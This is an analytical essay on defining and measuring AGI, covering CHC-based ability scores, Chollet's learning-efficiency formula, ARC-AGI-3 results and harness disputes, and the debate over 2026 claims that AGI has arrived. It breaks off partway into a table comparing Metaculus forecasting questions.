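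But the geometric mean is too sensitive near zero, where a single mark from a lenient grader can raise the result from 0 to 49 percent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* avoids a result of zero by replacing each zero score with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent on an earlier set of scores totaling 58, but the result depends on the number chosen. With the final scores, replacing the zero with 0.1 percent would give 31 percent.

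The paper's preferred measure averages the results over a range of means, from the harmonic to the arithmetic, and scores GPT-4 at 7 percent and GPT-5 at 24 percent. The paper supports this measure by noting that these scores are closer than the simple totals to the models' results on difficult reasoning benchmarks. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests have no common scale.

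A strict average, such as the geometric mean, also depends on how finely researchers divide the abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech and most of the marks for its voice, but none for rhythm, music or telling speech sounds apart. These marks add up to 6 out of 10 for auditory processing, but their geometric mean is close to zero. The geometric mean would also give a deaf professor an overall score of zero.

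The total also depends on how the abilities are divided. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count as three of the ten abilities, though all three consist largely of things people learn at school. If they counted as one ability, with their average as its score, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 47 percent.

The choice of average does not affect the threshold itself, because a system can reach 100 percent only by getting full marks for every ability. Even Khoja's figure of 95 percent would require more than half marks for each. The choice does affect measurements of progress before then, and a statement that GPT-5 was "halfway to AGI" depends heavily on it.

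### Human tests for machines

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. But its evidence consists mainly of correlations between people's test scores, so the theory, like g, can miss abilities that all healthy adults share. They partly allowed for this by giving 4 percent of the total score for not inventing facts, which hardly needs testing in people, but they can't use CHC theory to identify what else is missing.

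The online essay *a bad definition of agi* describes a possible gap in the ten abilities. A language model made a change the writer had requested, then called it a bad idea when the writer asked about it. The essay compares this to a hairdresser who cuts a customer's hair exactly as asked and then tells them it looks awful. One anecdote is weak evidence, and developers could perhaps train the habit away.

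Burnell and colleagues drew on a wider range of research, including experiments, brain scans and studies of patients. An experiment can reveal an ability that everyone shares, because it can compare the same people under different conditions. The group's list of abilities includes attention and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), which are not separate abilities in the Hendrycks score. It leaves out speed, which they would measure separately because it depends partly on hardware.

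A test may also measure different things in a person and in a model. Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance across two groups if test-takers with the same ability can expect the same score whichever group they belong to. A Swedish vocabulary test doesn't have it for locals and recent immigrants, because an immigrant with the same ability can score far lower. Similarly, a person who repeats twenty digits in order must have an exceptional memory, but a language model can copy them from its input.

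Visual puzzles can understate a model's reasoning ability because scores also depend on how well the model perceives the images. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. In another test, enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic greatly reduced models' scores, though people would hardly notice the difference. People see the shapes easily, so for them the puzzles mainly test reasoning.

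Researchers usually check for measurement invariance by fitting the same factors to each group's scores and comparing the loadings. This requires many test-takers, so scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone are not enough. Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models and did not find the four CHC abilities they had expected, which gives some reason to doubt that invariance holds between humans and models.

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, concludes that applying human tests to language models is a category error, like using recall tests to evaluate a database's "memory". His data are unreliable, since he reports both near-zero and perfect marks for the same knowledge questions. The database comparison also fails to support his conclusion, because a recall test is a sensible way to find out whether a database returns the right records.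 The mistake would be to infer that the database is also good at other things that people with good memories tend to do well.

Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they use CHC theory only as a checklist. They describe the theory as a map of human cognition and their definition as a collection of well-defined tasks. Khoja and Hiscott use the ten abilities to identify which skills a system lacks. Neither use requires the abilities to form the same factors in machines as in people. For example, a system that forgets yesterday's instructions has a defect regardless of what psychologists call the missing ability.

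This is a good defence of the individual tasks, but Hendrycks and colleagues also say they are checking whether AI systems have the underlying abilities that people have, and they dismiss workarounds as an illusion of generality. Checking this requires evidence that a test measures the same ability in people and AI systems. If they are only offering a checklist, they need some other reason to think that these ten abilities, weighted equally, are what a general system needs. Burnell and colleagues admit that their own list has the same gap, because researchers have yet to show how much each faculty matters for real-world tasks.

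## Testing how efficiently AI learns new tasks

A checklist of abilities mostly shows what a system can already do. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles while working at Google, thinks skill alone can't show intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can make a program skilled without making it intelligent, either by writing the necessary knowledge into it, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by training it on so many examples that it rarely encounters anything new.

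Chollet's extreme example of the second way is a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and copies the move from the stored situation most like the current one. With enough examples it could play almost any video game well, but it would be useless at a game it had no examples of. A real case is OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. However, it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and weaker players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its release to the public.

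Nobody is born knowing chess or has 45,000 years to practise it, so a person who plays well must have learned the game fairly efficiently. Their skill is therefore evidence that they could learn other things too. We can't infer the same from a machine's skill unless we know how the machine acquired it.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. His formula is:

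intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ P_C × GD / (P + E)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | How much the tester values skill at the task |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| P_C | The probability of a particular course of training, C (the sum covers only courses that lead to a solution) |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty: the share of the solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge or from what worked in training |
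| P | Prior knowledge: the share of the solution that the system starts with |
| E | Experience: the relevant new information that the system receives in training, relative to the size of the solution |

Suppose two systems always learn a task for which ω and θ are both 1 and GD is 0.4. Both start with a tenth of the solution, so P is 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4 and scores 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8. The second needs 0.7 and scores 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. A system with the whole solution built in would score zero, because its GD would be zero.

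Chollet's measure, like Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, depends on the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which nobody can calculate exactly. But Chollet averages only over tasks the tester has chosen, and he thinks these should matter to people. He agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is highly specialised, and considers it a mistake to aim for general intelligence in an absolute sense.

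Of the formula's three quantities (generalisation difficulty, prior knowledge and experience), the ARC-AGI tests control or count only experience, and only the experience a system gets during the test. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that his puzzles came with no measure of generalisation difficulty. He also thought it impractical to measure prior knowledge fully, so he tried to make it equal by requiring only what people know from early childhood, such as that objects persist, how to count a few things and what it means for one shape to be inside another. This approach works well for people, but not for a language model that has trained on similar puzzles.

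Intelligence may also involve more than efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

### From puzzles to games

Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, but language models did badly until they began to reason step by step. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

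ARC-AGI-2 (2025) kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle, so people need about five minutes to solve one. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5 percent on the first version and 95.8 percent on the second.

Developers may have achieved some of this progress by training models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check its answers and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives some evidence that models had at least seen ARC puzzles during training. Google's Gemini 3 received a puzzle as a grid of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but in its reasoning it matched the numbers to the colours that ARC uses.

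The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 games made by ARC Prize's own small studio. Twenty-five are public, 55 are semi-private for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private for ARC Prize's competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The easy first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

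The score depends on how many actions a player needs to complete each level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, an AI system that takes 10 scores 100 percent and one that takes 20 scores 25 percent. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human figure, so a completed level is worth at least 4 percent. A system can score slightly more than 100 percent on one level, which makes up for a weaker result on another, but its score for a whole game can't exceed 100 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the last has six times the weight of the first.

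Only actions in the game count, not thinking. The number of actions therefore measures experience in Chollet's sense, because it limits how much a player can find out by trial and error.

### How people did

To get the human figures, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. It recorded 2,893 attempts at 414 games by 486 people, though ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published with the data, gives the number of participants as 458. Participants played about nine games in a 90-minute session. They had one attempt at each game, received no instructions specific to it, and didn't know the study was related to AI. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

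The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's number of actions, but found that a lucky early choice could make that standard unreasonably high.

ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can. People finished 145 of the 342 recorded attempts at the public games, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game completed it, while only two of the fourteen who tried another did. The median also leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level. A system that scores 100 percent therefore does much better than the average participant, whose score OpenAI estimates at 48 percent.

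### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

These are some of the 2026 scores on the semi-private games:

| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Standard | 0.4% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.2% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.4% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | 0.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
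| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | Probably Provider Adapter | 100% |

"Standard" is ARC Prize's own minimal harness, which gives every model the same instructions and no tools. It changed slightly over the year. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports a June score of 1.5 percent, describes a new prompt that explicitly invited models to write notes for their next turn. The November figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't name the harness. The table lists GPT-6 at 99.95 percent, which matches the Provider Adapter result.

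In the spring, models could usually identify what an action did but not what it was for. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and found that the models often mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Frogger. Completing a level could also reinforce a mistake. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. It kept that theory throughout the second level, which required it to push objects and match shapes.

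### What the second harness preserves

GPT-5.6's low score puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not that reasoning, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold only about 42 pictures, even at one character per cell.

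OpenAI turned on two settings. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that this was the fairer test because it trains its models to work with both settings and uses both in its products.

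The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but Opus 5 was tested on the harder semi-private games. According to the article, Chollet replied that he would not accept a harness built for the benchmark but had no objection to general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

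ARC Prize had good reason to exclude custom harnesses. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0 to 97.1 percent, but the model scored 0 on another game with or without it. The researchers had built their understanding of particular games into the harness, and that understanding didn't carry over to others.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with both harnesses. Standard lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning, including these four:

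| Private reasoning | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra did better in Provider Adapter with no private reasoning than in Standard with maximum private reasoning. Without private reasoning, there were no hidden thoughts to preserve, so the gain presumably came from a fuller record of the game. The odd drop in performance in Standard when private reasoning went from "none" to "low" may have a similar cause, because a model that can't reason privately has to think in its reply, where it can keep the results as notes.

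ARC Prize now reports both the Standard figure, which compares models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter figure, which measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

A score therefore measures a model and its harness together. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain.

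But 99.9 percent is the better figure for comparing the model with people. The people in San Francisco remembered their thinking from one move to the next, and would surely have done worse without that memory. Provider Adapter gives the model a similar memory and contains no hints about the games.

### Human-level learning, at least in games

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In these games, Astra with Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and on average 51.7 percent fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. It had expected even successful AI systems to need far more exploration than people.

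This is good evidence that flexible learning has reached the human level in at least one setting. The semi-private games were unfamiliar, Astra had no instructions, and blind trial and error would have ruined its score. Its notes also suggest that it understood the rules. It invented a compact notation to record where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in what order. The spring models had failed to work these things out. Other companies' models also scored highly. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.1 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.7 percent, probably also with Provider Adapter.

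But counting actions is only one way to measure efficiency, and it favours a machine that has unlimited time to compute between moves. The participants earned $5 for each game they completed in a limited time, so they had more reason to finish quickly than to use few key presses. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while a participant cost about $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a participant's brain used per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

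Prior knowledge is a bigger uncertainty. *ARC-AGI-3* warned that developers could raise scores by training models on large numbers of imitation games. In posts quoted in a forum discussion between intenex and others, Chollet predicted in February that a leading model would saturate the test in about a year, and sooner if laboratories targeted it. It took about seven months. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI targeted the games, though the timing doesn't prove it. The same doubt applies to Opus 5, because Anthropic did not explain its sudden gain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. If Astra had practised on thousands of similar games, P in Chollet's formula would be large, and its efficiency would be lower than the number of actions implies.

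The games are also much simpler than most things people learn. Each has fixed rules, a few controls and a definite goal, and the player knows at once when a level is complete. The median successful attempt took people eight minutes. Learning to run a restaurant takes months, and the learner has to balance conflicting goals and may not find out for a year whether a decision was right.

Other tests give little sign that Astra improved as much elsewhere as it did in the games. TNW reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same score on its general index as the model it replaced. Astra improved at long office projects but got worse at some other tasks, including scientific programming. These tests partly measure existing knowledge, so they can't settle how well Astra learns, but they make it harder to treat the games as a sample of everything a person could learn. The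 evidence supports human-level learning in small, closed games, which is much narrower than learning "any skill a human can."

ARC Prize similarly called Astra's result meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Chollet reviewed that statement before publication, and his co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize says it made clear when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

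ARC Prize is considering how its next test could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Until now it has chosen tasks that untrained people could solve in minutes, so a low score showed something ordinary people could do and machines couldn't. Few ordinary people could invent anything important or improve an AI system in a 90-minute session, so a test of these abilities would need a different human standard.

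## Whether AGI still marks anything once AI matches people on many tasks

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Brockman replied that the world was moving into the AGI era, whether people dated it from Astra, the model before it or the one after.

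Neither man named a test that Astra had passed. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman had in mind OpenAI's description of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, but that description doesn't include a test either. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said OpenAI had expected AGI to be a point in time that everyone would agree on, but it hadn't turned out that way.

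In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman gave Huang a test by asking how soon an AI system could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang thought this was already possible and pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang's September post didn't mention the test. An analyst told Roytburg that such a company was still hypothetical.

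Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and it invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, so Huang has a financial interest in the claim. That interest doesn't make the claim false, but it is a good reason to look for evidence from people without one.

### Astra and the tests researchers had proposed

The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, examined the claims a week after Astra's release. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years, and concludes that none of these tests is generally accepted. They include:

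- Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation
- the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from its design
- the Coffee Test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen
- the Employment Test, in which a machine must do the jobs that people are paid to do

The AGI Society had evidence on the imitation game and the Lovelace Test only from earlier GPT models, and the Coffee Test requires a robot. Most of the direct evidence about Astra came from benchmarks. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs; and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Without human scores on the same tasks, it is hard to tell from these figures how Astra compares with people.

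The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with the abilities of several. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but Huang's claim was about Astra alone.

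The comparison also includes a list of ten tasks from a December 2024 bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage agree in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

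| Level required | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
| The most proficient people | Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

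The rules are fairly generous in other ways. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, and they allow some tailoring of a system to each task, but not ten completely separate systems. The judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it, provided it would take no more than about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

Six of the ten tasks on the list are expected of ordinary adults and experts, so a system that did all six would still need at least two of the last four to pass. Hardly anyone could do that. Roytburg presents the tasks as a way to make the standard of a well-educated adult more concrete, yet very few well-educated adults could win a Pulitzer or an Oscar. The list works for a bet about how far AI will get, but it is much too high a threshold for human-level generality, and a system could fail it while being more general than anyone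 alive.

Before Astra's release, Marcus wrote in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that he would be surprised if it managed even five of the bet's tasks. In a post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he added that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. That now looks too pessimistic. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra learned unfamiliar rules about as efficiently as people do, although these games are much smaller than most commercial ones. It also formalised the Navier–Stokes proof. The bet demands more consistency, since a system must formalise all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, but Astra seems to have made some progress on that task.

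### The case that AGI was already here

Seven months before Astra, some academics had declared that AGI had arrived. In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. Chen is a philosopher, and the other three work on linguistics, computer science and data science.

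They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and people are their standard example. No person is free of errors, good at everything or able to make revolutionary discoveries on demand, so they think it is unfair to require these things of a machine. They do require breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each.

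People judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head. Chen and his co-authors propose judging machines in the same way, by evidence that gets steadily more demanding. Johnson, writing for their university, describes three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Met by early 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy, adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields | Yes |
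| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No, but few people meet it |

At the lowest tier, a 2025 study at the same university found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they judged the real people to be human. Chen and his co-authors conclude that current language models have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do.

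*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, summarises the commentary, and several philosophers reply below the post. Daniel Story sees an inconsistency in the definition. Chen and his co-authors define AGI by what humans can do, yet they reject as anthropocentric the critics' requirement that AGI also be able to move and handle things. They could fix this by stating that motor skills don't count as cognitive, but the claim would then be narrower and would leave out much of what Gubrud meant by AGI in 1997.

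Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. A big enough table of stored answers could reply sensibly to anything typed on a keyboard, but nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person gives the same replies, we have good reason to infer intelligence because we know roughly how people arrive at their answers. He compares this with recognising fruit, where a glance is enough in an ordinary grocer's but not if you know someone has been making convincing fakes.

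Maudlin is right that where a system came from affects what its behaviour is evidence of. Chollet distrusts a program that copies stored moves from a video game for the same reason. But the objection is weaker when a system succeeds at something nobody could have stored in it, such as the Navier–Stokes proof.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature*. The longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that benchmark success isn't general intelligence and that similar answers can come from very different processes. Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news outlets, often reaching the same verdicts by different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models still gave confident ratings. We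 should therefore expect models to go wrong in cases where a careful person would stop and check.

Other parts of the reply are outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite 2023 estimates that AI could do few work tasks, but most of the relevant progress came later. They also play down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as quick recombinations of known techniques, applied to problems that were sometimes merely obscure, but Navier–Stokes is a well-known problem.

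They also accuse Chen and his co-authors of weakening the original meaning of AGI, which they describe as robust, flexible competence in new situations. Goertzel and Pennachin did include learning to solve unfamiliar problems in their account of AGI. But Gubrud's earlier use of the phrase was about replacing people in industry and war, so the term never had a single original standard.

The commentary is weakest on learning. Chen and his co-authors answer the complaint that models need far more data than children by pointing out that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays just as well as one who took one year. That is true of chess, but someone hiring an assistant also wants to know how fast the assistant will learn the next job, and past skill at chess doesn't show that. Almost all people, however much or little they know, can remember what they learned a few days earlier, while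 lasting memory was still a weakness of models in early 2026.

### Scores that don't go together

Stronger models have been released since February, and their scores are still very uneven. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

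The same announcement gave Astra only about 21 percent on the index of freelance projects, meaning its work wasn't as good as a professional's on about four in five of them. Yet the model, which Huang called AGI, could solve almost all of a set of research-level mathematics problems. A mathematician who could solve those problems might also be a poor freelance designer, and no single freelancer could do all the projects in the index well, since each one goes to a specialist.

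A score of 21 or 41 percent may therefore be far above what one ordinary person would get. Such a score doesn't refute Chen and his co-authors, who compare AI with individuals, but it counts against the claim that Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, where the fair comparison is with specialists.

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, tests models on 544 questions that people find easy, adapted from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average for the five fell to 86 percent.

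If a model always failed the same 3 percent of questions and got the rest right every time, its score would have stayed at 97 percent under the stricter rule. The fall means models sometimes fail questions they can answer. This is a serious problem in long jobs. A worker who has a 97 percent chance of getting each step right, and who doesn't notice and correct their mistakes, has a 54 percent chance of completing 20 steps without one.

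The exam probably makes models look somewhat less reliable than they are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built it from known failures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so much of the weakness is in seeing rather than reasoning. But either kind of error is a problem for a user who needs a diagram read correctly.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Marcus's explanation is that developers can generate any number of mathematics problems, have a program check the answers, and train models on the results. They can do much the same with code, but nobody can automatically check a military strategy or generate a million realistic wars for models to train on.

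This probably explains part of the difference between Astra's scores on mathematics and freelance work. However, the freelance projects are fairly open-ended, and the best score on them rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, so AI is also improving quickly at open-ended work, from a much lower starting point. Whether the difference is still growing depends on how one measures it, because scores on many mathematics tests are already near the maximum.

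### Why another success doesn't settle the argument

One common explanation for the disagreement is that critics keep moving the threshold. Musser writes that after each advance, from chess and Go to chatbots, people in the field moved it so that machines still fell short. The consultancy Forrester directs this criticism at Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It says he helped develop the definition based on a well-educated adult, but answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

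Marcus chose the harder standard, but he had published the ten tasks 20 months before Astra came out, so he didn't invent them to exclude it. Other people have lowered the threshold, for example by dropping physical work. Musser says AI companies now want to erase the boundary that earlier researchers kept redrawing. Enthusiasts have also raised the threshold. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say AGI now really mean superintelligence.

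When people hold different fixed thresholds for AGI, it can also look as though a single threshold is moving. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig were satisfied in 2023, when they announced that AGI had arrived because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Chen and his co-authors were satisfied by February 2026 and Brockman by September. Each time, those who are satisfied stop objecting and those with stricter standards continue, so it sounds as though "the critics" have changed their minds. To show that a particular critic has moved the threshold, one would have to find a test that the critic once accepted and now rejects.

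A second explanation is that the old tests were poor measures of general intelligence. Chess was one such test until Deep Blue, which could only play chess, passed it. In 2014 Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a teenage boy, reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges, although conversation had seemed a safer test than chess.

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that tests can overstate or understate ability. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to the body language of the people around him. A test-taker can also look stupid because it doesn't know the procedure or can't see the materials properly. Language models have had both problems, because their training data contained puzzles similar to those on the tests and because they misread pictures.

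Marcus says people commit a fallacy of composition when they see that a system is excellent at one kind of hard problem and conclude that it will be excellent at all kinds. The gap between Astra's scores on mathematics and its scores on freelance projects supports his argument. A weakness of the argument is that a critic can apply it to any test after a machine has passed. It is more convincing when the testers state the limits beforehand, as ARC Prize did when it launched its games and said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

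The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave a third explanation in June 2026. He argued that the term AGI has a vague boundary but is useful while AI is still far from reaching it. Place names often work the same way. A road sign that says "London 300 miles" is useful even though nobody agrees on exactly where London begins. A driver already in the suburbs gets little help from the word "London" and needs a street name instead.

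When Goertzel and Pennachin's book appeared in 2006, no machine came close to matching the median adult or the best specialist, so nobody had to decide which of the two AGI meant. The term only had to distinguish their work from chess programs, and it still distinguishes Astra from Deep Blue. But whether Astra has reached AGI now depends almost entirely on which adult one compares it with, which tasks one counts and how often it has to get them right.

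Chen and his co-authors accept that no test gives a sharp cutoff for general intelligence and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They think it is enough to have clear cases, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which don't. But the early 2026 models weren't a clear case, which makes the argument less secure. They could win olympiad medals, but according to Todd they were worse than almost all humans at managing a project lasting more than a couple of days.

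Irving's explanation fits the record best. Moving thresholds and poor tests are real problems, but people would still disagree about Astra if both were solved. The boundary of AGI is also vaguer than Brockman suggested when he said that AGI might be Astra, the model before it or the next one. AI crossed the threshold in 2023 by Agüera y Arcas's standard, but it had still not crossed OpenAI's at the end of 2026 if the company's charter includes physical work.

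### What AGI forecasts are about

Vagueness about what counts as AGI matters more to forecasters as AGI gets closer. When every definition seemed half a century from being met, not knowing which one someone meant could shift a forecast by ten years, and that was tolerable. For someone who expects AGI within five years, a difference in definitions can account for their entire disagreement with another forecaster.

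Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two questions about the arrival of AGI, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* includes among the proposed tests. One asks about "weakly general" AI and the other about general AI. Each requires a single system to meet four conditions:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
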